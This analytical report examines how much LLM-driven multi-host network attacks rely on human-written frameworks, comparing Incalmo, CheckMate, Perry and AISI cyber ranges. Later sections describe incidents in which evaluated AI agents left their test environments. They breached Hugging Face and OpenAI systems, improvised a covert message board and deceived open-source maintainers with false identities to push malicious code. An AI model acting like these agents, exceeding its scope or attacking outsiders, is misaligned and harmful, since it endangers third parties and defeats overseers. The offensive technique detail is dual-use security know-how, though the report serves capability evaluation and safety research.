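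The attack graph service works out how to get from one machine to another. An attack graph consists of a set of states *S* that an attacker could be in, a set of actions *A* ⊆ *S* × *S* that lead from one state to another, a set of starting states *S*₀ and a set of goal states *S*g. A state might be "has control of the web server", and an action might be using a password found there to enter a database. An attack succeeds completely if its path includes every goal state.

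Most software for making attack graphs is built for defenders and assumes complete knowledge of the network, often from a human expert. Incalmo's attackers start with almost none, so its service works from whatever the record contains and finds new paths as the record grows. It uses a brute-force search, which tries every possibility and is fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines. Both the model and the task agents can query the service, and the model can use the answer as a recommendation for what to do next.

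The command-and-control service manages captured machines. After a break-in, a small program on the machine stays in contact with the attacker's server and runs the commands it receives. Incalmo takes this component from Caldera, MITRE's older attack system. Without it, a model would have to keep several connections open through a chain of machines, and Singer and colleagues found that earlier systems often did this in fragile ways. With it, the model can name any captured machine and assign it a task, and no longer has to decide how to maintain control of the machine.

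### The run on the Equifax-like network

Singer and colleagues built one of their networks as a replica of Equifax's, using a public report on the breach. Its 50 machines are two web servers reachable from outside and 48 databases. Successive versions of the paper describe attacks on it by Anthropic's models, first Sonnet 3.5 and later Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 3.5 requested a list of the machines it had access to and learned that it controlled one, outside the target network. It soon sought higher privileges on that machine, which was pointless because it already had full control. It then scanned the address range from the prompt and found the two web servers. It entered one of them, searched it and found 48 sets of login details. It used these to enter a database server and copied the data there. It then worked through the remaining databases and had copied the data from all 48 by the end of the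 54-minute run. Sonnet 4 took a similar route, except that the first web server was a dead end and it found the login details on the second.

The division of decisions was fairly consistent throughout. The table follows the route through the network and includes Sonnet 4's detour.

| Step | What the model chose | What the authors' code chose |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the outer network | To scan, from which machine, and which addresses | Which scanners to run, with what settings, and which results to record |
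| Enter a web server | Which server to enter, and from which machine | Which exploit to use and how to keep control of the server afterwards |
| Respond to the dead end | To turn to the other web server | Where to look on the first server and what counted as useful there |
| Search the other web server | To look for information on it | Which directories to search and how to recognise login details |
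| Enter a database | To move on to the databases, and which to enter first | How to use the stored login details |
| Take its data | To take the data, and from which machine | Which path the data would follow out of the network |
| Continue | To repeat the procedure on the other databases | Nothing, apart from keeping the record up to date |
| Finish | When to declare the attack over | To end the run at the time limit if the model had not done so |

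The model chose every destination, and the code supplied nearly all the technique. But a choice means little if only one option is sensible. The model started with one machine and one range of addresses, so almost any planner would have run a scan. The login details on the web server then pointed fairly clearly to the databases.

Giving up on the first web server required more judgement. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists deciding when to switch between attack paths among the challenges that language models of the time struggled with. Sonnet 4 still depended on the code for this decision, because it had no command line to inspect the server itself. If the task agent had missed a password, the model would have received the same discouraging report.

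The model's choice to continue after the first database probably mattered most for the harm done. If it had stopped there, it would have taken the data from one database instead of 48. Continuing took persistence more than skill, and the researchers could have built it into the tooling with a simple loop. They left it to the model, and in other trials models often stopped after reaching one goal. A model can therefore have discretion over a very consequential decision without needing much competence to make it.

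### How much of the planning the attack graph does

The model may not have chosen every destination itself. It could query the attack graph service for a route to a certain machine and then follow the result. If it did, the researchers' search code did part of the planning.

Attack systems often combine a model's planning with human-written structure. Wang and colleagues compare ten systems, eight of which use a language model as the planner. Seven of those eight guide the model with an aid such as a task tree, a graph or a running summary. The exception is CAI, the open-source agent that Mayoral-Vilches helps develop, in which the model chooses among specialised tools and agents without a separate planning structure.

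Human-written planning code has a much larger role in CheckMate. It has a predefined set of attack actions, each with preconditions and effects. For example, one action has the effect of identifying a web application, which is a precondition for trying exploits against it. The planning code checks the preconditions against the system's information about the target and lists the available actions. A language model picks one, and a coding agent carries it out using a prepared instruction. If the output doesn't fit a standard format, a language model interprets it and updates the system's information. If the code finds a complete sequence of actions that leads to the goal, it can follow that sequence directly. Otherwise the cycle continues until the system reaches the goal or has explored every available action.

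Wang and colleagues call CheckMate's planning code the system's "brain" and say at one point that it selects the next step, but in their detailed procedure the language model selects it. Both descriptions are partly true, because reducing thousands of possible actions to a short list is a large part of planning, and so is choosing well from that list. Conventional code does much of the planning in CheckMate, and a model executes the steps. Incalmo divides the work the other way, with the model planning and conventional code executing. Calling both "LLM-driven attacks" would hide this difference.

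CheckMate's model has to choose from the list it receives, while Incalmo's model can ignore the attack graph and name any machine it knows about. Incalmo's task agents cannot ignore the graph. When the model selects a machine to enter, the agent for moving between hosts always queries the graph for possible ways in. Human-written code therefore plans the details of each move, even in runs where the model never consults the graph. Whether that code also influences the choice of destination depends on what the model does during the run.

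Singer and colleagues remark that models often failed to use the service when it would have helped. In many partly successful trials, a query would have shown the model more paths to explore. The researchers speculate that models may have seen few examples of multi-host attacks or attack graphs in training. The missed queries are evidence that the graph did not direct those attacks, but they come from trials that only partly succeeded. Models in fully successful trials may have consulted the service more often, and the remark does not include a count.

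The logs of a run could be better evidence of how much planning the model did than a description of the software. They would show how often the model queried the attack graph and whether its next action matched the result. If it queried the graph before every move and took the first path returned, a brute-force search did most of the planning. If the model chose its own target and used the graph to check the route, it contributed much more to the plan.

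To reach the data on Enterprise B, one of the earlier test networks, a model had to scan from outside to find vulnerable web servers, then scan again from inside to find a management server. The attack graph service gave no help here because it could not account for divisions within a network or for which machines could contact one another. None of the models performed the second scan successfully, and other possible targets distracted them. Singer and colleagues suggest extending the service to cover such cases. If the same models then succeeded, the attack would run as independently as before, but the new code would have supplied the decisive piece of planning.

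## What experiments show when the action layer is added, removed or replaced

Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested language models with and without Incalmo's action layer to find out what it contributes to an attack. The first version of their paper, *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, used ten emulated networks of virtual machines running real software. A later version used 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts each and named the collection MHBench.

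### Attacks with and without the layer

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 attacked all 40 networks, with five trials on each and 75 minutes per trial. An attack succeeded if the model obtained at least one critical asset, such as a file from a database or control of an important machine. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 networks with Incalmo and in 3 with ExpertPromptShell, which gave it a command-line shell and an expert prompt.

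A gap of 34 networks is too large to be due to chance, but the criterion is generous, since stealing one file counts as much as stealing 48. The first version of the paper separated partial success from full success and tested six models. With Incalmo, at least one model took something in nine of the ten networks and took everything in five. With a shell, the only success was in one trial, when Sonnet 3.5 took one of 25 files. These figures give each model's best result from five trials, because Singer and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can try again. Full success was seldom reliable. Only Haiku 3.5 achieved it in all five trials, and only on one network, which was inspired by the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company.

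The first version also compared larger and smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For models of that generation, having the action layer mattered more than model size. Small models with Incalmo took everything in five of the ten networks, while large models with a shell did not do so in any of them. In one network, each of 25 machines held the password to another. Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo took all 25 files there, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 with a shell took only the one file mentioned above.

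The choice of model still made a difference, even though all six models had the same layer. Four took all the data from the Equifax replica, and the other two took only some. Anthropic reports that one model failed completely on the Colonial Pipeline replica, while the rest had at least partial success. Chance may explain part of this variation, with only five trials each.

### Why the shell attacks failed

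To find out what went wrong when models used a shell, Singer and colleagues studied two networks closely, the Equifax replica and the chain of 25 machines. For each network, they wrote a reference solution by hand that listed the tasks needed to reach every critical asset and the commands for each task. The Equifax solution has 246 tasks. They then compared the models' commands with these solutions. They labelled a task irrelevant if its program and machine appeared nowhere in the solution, after checking that the model had not found another valid route.

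Between 47 and 90 per cent of the tasks were irrelevant. The models carried out between 6 and 41 per cent of the relevant ones wrongly, for example by running a scan with settings that could not reveal the flaw they were looking for. Of the 235 relevant and correct commands the models issued in the first version's analysis, 229 were scans that found machines, and the models could hardly get into the network.

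These percentages describe how the attacks went, but they don't show which kind of help would have made them succeed. They seem to point to bad planning more than bad execution, but the researchers knew where the flaws were, while the models had to find them. Guessing passwords was irrelevant because no password in these two networks was guessable, and an attacker could learn that only by trying. Execution errors can also cause irrelevant tasks later. If a badly configured scan reports that a server has no flaws, a model that relies on the report will look for another way in, and everything it tries from then on may be useless.

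### What the test networks leave out

The 40 networks contain only known flaws. A program checked that every generated network had a path to each goal, which real networks may not have. Brian Singer, the lead researcher, said in comments published by CIO Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks.

The networks also had no defenders, so the attacker lost only time when an attempt failed. That matters for a score based on the best of several trials, because on a defended network the first failure might alert the defenders. *Perry*, by Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of the difference defences make. It presents a related system for testing deception, in which defenders plant decoy machines and passwords to distract intruders. Without decoys, Sonnet 3.7 with a shell took data in 2 of 10 trials. In 30 trials with three kinds of deception, it took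 nothing and spent about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to MHBench, the Incalmo group's benchmark. It first compared two language models as attackers on eight undefended scenarios, with a 60-minute limit. It then put defenders into two of the networks where attacks had run to completion, either one on a well-chosen machine or one on every machine.

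The Incalmo experiments also used old models, the most recent from 2025, and newer models have completed multi-host intrusions without an action layer. The 37-to-3 result therefore shows what the tested models needed, but it is a poor guide to what current models need. The experiments are still useful for studying autonomy because the researchers took the layer apart and tested its parts.

### Taking the layer apart

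An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part does. The researchers ran the ablations of Incalmo's tasks and services on ten networks, and the tests with model-run task agents on three.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Gave the model 19 low-level actions instead of the five high-level tasks | No model took any asset in any network |
| Denied the model the network record and the attack graph | Models lost between one and five networks |
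| Put a language model in place of every task agent | Failed in all three networks |
| Put a language model in place of one task agent at a time | Could still succeed |
| Used Caldera, with its scripted actions and no language model | Made little headway |

People had written all 19 low-level actions, which included reading a file and exploiting a particular flaw in a web server. The actions mirrored the library that Incalmo's own task agents use, and the model could still consult the network record and the attack graph. Although it had nearly all the components used in the successful runs, Sonnet 3.5 did worse than it had with an ordinary shell.

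Human-written code helped the models only when it put the ingredients together, as Incalmo's task agents do when they match a machine's weakness with an exploit. With the 19 actions, the model had to do the matching itself. People also wrote the code that does the matching, so the ablation doesn't suggest that the models needed less human work. They needed a more specific kind, in which someone had already decided how to get from an intention to a result.

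With the 19 actions, the models had to decide how to carry out each step as well as which step to take, and they could not use that extra discretion well enough to make progress. When the five tasks settled the method in advance, the same models could complete an attack without human help. By Feng and colleagues' test, the more restricted version would therefore be the more autonomous one.

The researchers tested something closer to planning by denying the model the two information services. The task agents could still use them, but the model had to remember what it had found and work out its route from its context window. All the models did worse, but none failed completely. Even GPT-4o mini, one of the small models, still took something in two networks. The models therefore had some planning ability of their own but did better with the services. Because the researchers removed both services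 at once, the result doesn't show whether the models had trouble finding routes or just lost track of passwords.

When language models replaced Incalmo's human-written task agents, attacks could still work with one agent replaced, but none worked with all of them replaced. A plausible reason is that errors accumulate. If an attack needs five steps in a row and each works 70 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 17 per cent of the time. A planner can retry one unreliable step among several reliable ones, but it has much more trouble when any step may have failed without a clear report. Three networks are too few to show which agents a model could reliably replace, but the single replacements show that a model could sometimes do part of the work that Incalmo normally gives to conventional code.

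Caldera failed despite its large library of actions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the language model was essential. When Singer and colleagues built Incalmo on top of Caldera, they found that Caldera's built-in library supported none of the five high-level tasks, so they wrote their own implementations. Caldera by itself lacked these implementations as well as Incalmo's planner. Its poor result confirms that a large library is not enough, but it can't show what the language model added to Incalmo.

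### Other comparisons of human-written structure

The Incalmo group also tested PentestGPT, which helps a model plan but leaves a person to enter the commands. They ran three trials on each of the ten original networks. To avoid adding their own skill, they entered only specific commands that PentestGPT proposed, and they ended the trial if it proposed none after a second request. PentestGPT did not reach a goal in any network. Planning help was of little use to these models when they still had to write correct commands. However, the test was harsh, because PentestGPT's designers expected the operator to contribute some judgement.

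A small experiment with Perry isolates execution better, although it concerns defence. The researchers described three deception strategies in plain language, such as deploying ten decoy machines, and asked Sonnet 3.7 to write the code. The model wrote correct programs for all three using Perry's high-level actions, but with ordinary low-level tools its code was wrong and did not run without errors. The prompts already stated the strategy, so the model had little planning to do. An abstraction layer can evidently help a model that has a strategy but can't write the commands to carry it out.

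Human work on either the planning or the execution can compensate for a weaker model. The fixed attack tree brought a small open model close to GPT-4 by imposing structure on its planning. Incalmo took over the execution, which let small models outperform large ones.

The results for VulnBot and STRIATUM-CTF suggest that more structure is not always better. CheckMate, which joins a classical planner to a coding agent, also changes which component chooses the list of next steps, so a higher success rate would not by itself mean that the agent had become better at planning. These systems differ in how much of their material is human-written, which part of the attack that material covers and how capable the model is, so comparing whole systems can't show which of these factors caused a difference in results.

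Most of this work used single machines. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI penetration-testing systems, notes that networks of many hosts are relatively expensive to build and maintain. It identifies their main challenge as coordinating strategy across hosts, which a single machine cannot test.

### The comparison nobody ran

The most direct test of Incalmo's planner would be to replace it with something much simpler, such as a program that chooses tasks and machines at random or follows a fixed rule, and measure how often the layer still succeeds. Neither the ten-network nor the 40-network version of the paper reports such a test, so it is impossible to tell whether Sonnet 4's planning was responsible for most of the 37 successes or whether almost any planner would have done as well.

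The Incalmo researchers had reason to test whether a language model directs attacks better than a script does. The first version of their paper quotes an earlier finding that Llama 3 405B, a large open model, showed no substantial planning ability beyond scripted automation. The test would also take little work, because Incalmo's published code already includes example attacks directed by state machines, simple programs that move through a preset series of phases.

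Perry comes closest to supplying the missing baseline. Its scripted attackers use the same five high-level actions and the same kinds of information service as Incalmo. The two systems are so closely related that the prompt in the first Incalmo paper described the model as using "the Perry framework". One script performs a depth-first search, following each new lead as far as it goes before returning to older ones. After capturing a machine, it searches the machine, takes any critical data and puts newly discovered targets at the top of its list. It then attacks the target at the top.

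Singer and colleagues ran this script three times on each of five networks without deception. On average, it reached 100 per cent of its goals on four networks and 66 per cent on the fifth. One of the four was an Equifax replica with the same 48 databases as Incalmo's. A script whose rule takes three sentences to describe therefore matched the best result of any language model on Incalmo's version of that network. Against simple deception, with 10 decoy machines and 50 decoy passwords, the script still took 86 per cent of the Equifax data. That share fell to 3 per cent when the defenders added detailed monitoring and responded to what they saw.

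This suggests that a good script would succeed on many of the 40 MHBench networks, but it doesn't establish how many. The researchers built Perry's five networks by hand and knew them when they wrote the script. Three trials is also a small sample.

The way MHBench's 30 networks were generated is another reason to expect a high score. The generating program put a goal on 30 per cent of the machines that were not in the network's outermost part, then created a chain of flaws leading to each goal. If those chains are the only source of flaws, every machine an attacker can capture leads towards a goal, and an attacker who needs to reach only one could move around without much direction and still succeed.

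A random planner might do much worse than a depth-first script, because it could spend the 75 minutes rescanning the same machines or trying to take data from machines that have none. If it succeeded anyway, that would mean the layer and the network left few ways to fail. A script's success would instead mean that a person could have written an adequate plan in advance, and the script would account for some of that success.

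### Dividing the credit

The missing number limits how precisely anyone can divide the credit for Incalmo's results. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard method for dividing a joint result among contributors that depend on one another. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

The following illustrative calculation does not come from the Incalmo papers. It treats the model and the layer as two contributors and measures success by the number of networks won out of 40. The attacker wins 0 with neither, 3 with the model and a shell, and 37 with the model and the layer. Let *x* be the unknown number it would win with the layer and a simple planner in place of the model.

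If the model joins first, it adds 3. If it joins after the layer, it adds 37 − *x*. The layer adds *x* if it joins first and 37 − 3 = 34 if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- Model: (3 + 37 − *x*) / 2 = 20 − *x*/2
- Layer: (*x* + 34) / 2 = 17 + *x*/2

The two values always add up to 37, but the division between them depends heavily on *x*.

| Networks won by the simple planner (*x*) | Credit to the model | Credit to the layer | Model's share |
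|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17 | 54% |
| 20 | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| 34 | 3 | 34 | 8% |

If the simple planner won no networks, the model would get slightly more than half the credit, even though it won only 3 networks with a shell, because the layer would have been useless without something able to direct it. If the simple planner won 34, the model would get very little. Subtracting 3 from 37 credits the layer with 34 of the successes, which is correct only when *x* is 34. Perry's results make values near the bottom of the table more plausible than those near the top, at least for a scripted planner.

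The credit also changes with the model, even if the layer stays the same. Suppose a newer model won 30 networks with a shell and still won 37 with Incalmo. With *x* at 20, the model's credit would be 23.5 and the layer's would be 13.5, compared with 10 and 27 for Sonnet 4. The same 8,000 lines of Python would contribute about a third of the success instead of most of it. A statement about how much tooling contributes to an attack therefore needs to specify the model, the networks and the alternative to each component.

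### A share of success is not a share of direction

Even an exact value for *x* would not show how autonomous the model was. The Shapley calculation measures how much each component contributed to winning, whereas direction concerns who made the choices during the attack. A component can contribute a lot without making any of those choices.

Suppose the depth-first script won 34 networks. Sonnet 4's credit would then be only 3 out of 37, but in its own runs it would still have chosen which machines to enter and in what order. The script's success would show that those choices were easy, not that somebody else had made them. If the attacker then replaced Sonnet 4 with the script, the success rate might hardly change, but the rule for ordering the targets would now be built in.

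A model can also receive a lot of credit for an attack while directing almost none of it. For example, a script might specify every target and every step of a break-in but need a language model to read a password from a badly scanned document. The attack always fails if either is missing, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit, even though the model made no choices about the attack.

The number of networks won also does not reflect choices that affect how much harm an attack does. Perry's second scripted attacker, modelled on the criminal group DarkSide, uses the same tools as the depth-first script but follows a different plan. It spreads through a network first and takes data only at the end, whereas the depth-first script takes data as it goes. In a network of 25 machines that all held critical data, the depth-first script reached all of its goals on average and the DarkSide script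 reached 33 per cent. Both would probably count as successes under MHBench's criterion, although the depth-first script took about three times as much data.

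## Intrusions by models given only general-purpose tools

The substitution test is a simple way to check whether an attack's direction came from the special tooling. The model is given only general-purpose tools, and if it still reaches the same goal, the special tooling saved it effort but did not supply the direction. Dividing the credit more precisely would take many more experiments. The models that Singer and colleagues tried in 2025 mostly failed the test, since they could hardly get into a network without an action layer. Newer models have done much better on test networks, and in the summer of 2026 some of them attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

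### What the substitution test can show

A fair test changes only the tooling and keeps the model, the network, the starting position and the definition of success the same. The model also needs a large budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, because typing every command takes far more of them than naming a high-level step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, most of them with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Results in cybersecurity and several other fields improved substantially, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. A model that fails without its tooling on a small budget might therefore have succeeded with a larger one.

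Even with a generous budget, a model's failure is hard to interpret, because the missing tooling might equally have supplied direction, technique or memory. Incalmo's models chose which machines to enter but made no progress when they had to work out how to enter them.

A pass is more informative. It establishes that the model didn't need the tooling's authors to make its choices. But it concerns what the model can do, which may differ from what it did when it had the tooling. A capable model that follows a fixed playbook is not directing the attack, even if it could have managed without one.

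The test also does not remove all the human work. People wrote the command line, the network scanner and the harness that connects them to the model. Kali Linux includes programs that launch ready-made attacks on known flaws, so a model with "general-purpose" tools may still use many techniques that people developed. But their developers knew nothing about the target network and left most decisions about it open. The test therefore compares a large amount of relevant human work with a smaller, less relevant amount.

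### Claude without Incalmo

Anthropic has come closest to running the test on the kind of network that Incalmo was built for. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes the company's announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the company's test networks with only a command line and the standard programs in Kali Linux, without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed.

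Anthropic compared three attacks on the Equifax replica to show the change. Sonnet 3.5 with a command line spent a long time exploring the machine it started on and searching it for passwords. It stopped without scanning the target network, after concluding that its environment was too restricted. The same model with Incalmo took the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 had only the command line and Kali, but it scanned a web server, identified the application running there, recalled a serious flaw in it and wrote a working attack. It then found login details on the server and used the server to get to the databases, which it could not reach directly.

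Sonnet 4.5 thus chose the exploit, the places to look for login details and the path for the stolen data itself, all of which Incalmo's code decides for the model. The lack of a test with a simpler planner also matters less here, because a bare command line offers no short list of finished routines, and a program that chose commands at random would almost certainly never get in.

This was still a limited success. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on this network, and without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested. In the attack that Anthropic describes, it took only "2+" database files, so it reached the same goal as the Incalmo run only if any theft counts as success. There were no active defences. The three-way comparison changes both the model and the tooling, and it is incomplete without a run of Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo.

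The choice of network may have helped too. Intruders used the same flaw to breach Equifax in 2017, and people have written a great deal about that breach. A model that had learned about it in training could find a replica easier than an unfamiliar but otherwise equally difficult network.

Anthropic concludes from the comparison that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to adapt when something failed. The claim about what it lacked is well supported, but the claim about strategic reasoning depends on the run with Incalmo, which may have required very little strategy.

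### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, has produced the largest set of results with newer models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In one that simulates a company network, called The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, ending with stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

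McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, report that each model ran in a simple loop like the one Codex uses, with Kali Linux's programs, some additional security tools and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. When the history grew too long, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. The software reported to the model whether it had finished the task, but not whether it had made partial progress.

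This is human-built support, but it contains much less of the attack than Incalmo does. Incalmo records predetermined types of findings, whereas a model that summarises its own history selects what to keep. The only decision AISI's software took over was when to stop, so the model didn't have to judge whether it had done enough.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved Cooling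 Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range had defenders, defensive software or any penalty for setting off alerts. The models also started with access to the network, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

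The layout of the ranges also helped the models. AISI describes the ranges as networks in which experts arranged hosts and weaknesses into sequential chains of attack, so any weakness an intruder finds probably advances the attack. The same may be true of MHBench. The designers built their knowledge of the route into the network, so taking away the model's tools does not remove that help.

AISI's next published milestone, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), dealt with this problem by using a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and had experts review its security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, 11 and 12 runs respectively.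 An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, although AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that.

AISI gave the models only a high-level goal and no human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that internet access was off throughout, so the models could not download other people's attack software during a run and could use only what was already on the machine or what they made themselves. AISI didn't know of a route through the network, so it could not have supplied a tool containing one. The software on the machine may have contributed general techniques, but the models must have found the route themselves.

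GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a solution was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At these prices, an attacker without a purpose-built framework is at little disadvantage, at least against a network like this one.

Zero Energy was an easier target than its security controls might suggest, because it had automated controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The runs therefore resemble attacks by someone who already has a foothold, and AISI plans to test entry from outside separately. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this leaves an intruder fewer ways in as well as less to navigate. AISI switched off the models' cyber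 safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability, not what a member of the public could get the released versions to do.

None of AISI's results comes from a strict substitution test, because AISI did not run the same models with an action layer for comparison. This hardly matters for the models that succeeded. If a model already succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, an action layer has no failures to prevent and could at most make the attack faster or cheaper.

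### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. Each task requires a model to find and exploit a security flaw in an assigned target.

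OpenAI's staff chose the tasks and ran the models as agents in isolated environments with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. They turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. They had also trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. They had not given it an attack framework, a list of outside targets or any instruction to leave the test environment.

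On 8 July, agents reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into it using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws they found in the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

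In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's own timeline and gets 17,613 recorded actions. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

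The agents acted highly independently during the intrusion, but only because the people who could have stopped them did not know about it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the research environment on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, other staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They took the service offline, added protections and let the cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents a week later.

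The agents had unusually broad discretion. People chose the network in Incalmo's runs and in AISI's ranges, but here they chose only the final goal of solving the evaluation tasks. The agents decided that attacking another company would serve that goal, then selected the machines, the methods and the data to take. The staff's decisions made the attack possible, and training for persistence may well have made it more likely, but the staff did not choose Hugging Face as the target or specify how to get in.

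The Hugging Face breach complements AISI's cyber ranges as evidence of what models can do. It avoids the main objections to AISI's tests because Hugging Face is a working company with a security team and no planted attack route. But it lacks the tests' experimental controls. Many agents in separate evaluations contributed to the breach and shared what they found, so it can't show how often one model starting alone would have succeeded.

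### AISI's July test

Later the same month, AISI had its own incident during an exercise that compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

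While looking for a way to solve its range, that agent found a public open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. To persuade the maintainers to accept the change, it sent them deceptive emails and created false identities, one of which posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the change. A member of the public warned that the change contained malware, and a maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this activity.

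People had set up the conditions for this. AISI's staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope.

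Willison considers it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. He may be right that such attacks were likely, but that doesn't mean people directed them. The faulty prompts are the best evidence that people steered the agents, even if by accident, because they closed off the intended route. But AISI says that in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. And a prompt that implies the ordinary route is blocked does not specify a software project, a false reviewer or an email.

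AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic investigated similar incidents in its own testing and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In one of those cases, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python users install software. Such mistakes matter when judging the model's intentions, but the choices were still the model's own, including the Mythos 5 agent's choice of the wrong target in AISI's test.

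The test is weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than the Hugging Face breach, because the attack failed and never became a multi-host intrusion. The model had broad discretion and poor judgement about where it was. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

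### Tools that models write during a run

In several of these cases, the models also built some of the same kinds of tools that people had built for Incalmo. According to Thesis9, both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses on Zero Energy and made their own tools instead of only applying known techniques. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

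The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented example. After agents learned how to run code on the company's servers, one of them wrote a small program that let agents keep sending instructions to captured servers and collect the results. The agents shared discoveries on a message board they improvised inside a service that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. They then developed a protocol for the board, with rules for sorting messages, addressing them to particular agents, sharing files and resolving conflicts between agents' actions. Together, the board and protocol performed many of the functions of an attack framework.

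| Part of the attack | Incalmo | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | The user sets it | OpenAI's staff set the evaluation tasks |
| Target | The user chooses a network | Agents chose the company |
| Ways into machines | Researchers assembled a library of exploits | Agents found flaws and exposed login details |
| Control of captured machines | MITRE's programmers wrote the component | An agent wrote a control program |
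| Shared records | Researchers wrote a database and the code that fills it | Agents improvised a message board and its rules |

The agents still relied on a lot of human work. People wrote the harness, the programming languages, the package service and the public websites that the agents used. OpenAI had also given its agents a shared login for the package service, which made the first message board possible without a break-in. When agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, they took a published attack on a recently disclosed flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on. Apart from that published attack, most of this software has nothing to do with intrusion, and none of the people who wrote it decided anything about these attacks.

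Software that a model writes during a run doesn't count as tooling, but it can outlast the run. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts, files and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents reused them. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found code and keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. For those later agents, the material was tooling, since it existed before they started and worked as it would have if a person had written it. Their runs would therefore count as using purpose-built attack software, unless the definition required a human author.

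Inherited tools can also make a model look more capable than it is alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy, ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers by reproducing a technique that the research model had already worked out. Another GPT-5.6 agent read protected data with a login it found on the message board. Zero Energy and Hugging Face are too different to compare directly, and Zero Energy offered no internet access. A substitution test would have to remove what the other agents left behind, as well as what people built, to show how much GPT-5.6 Sol could have done by itself.

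## Human-written frameworks in real intrusions

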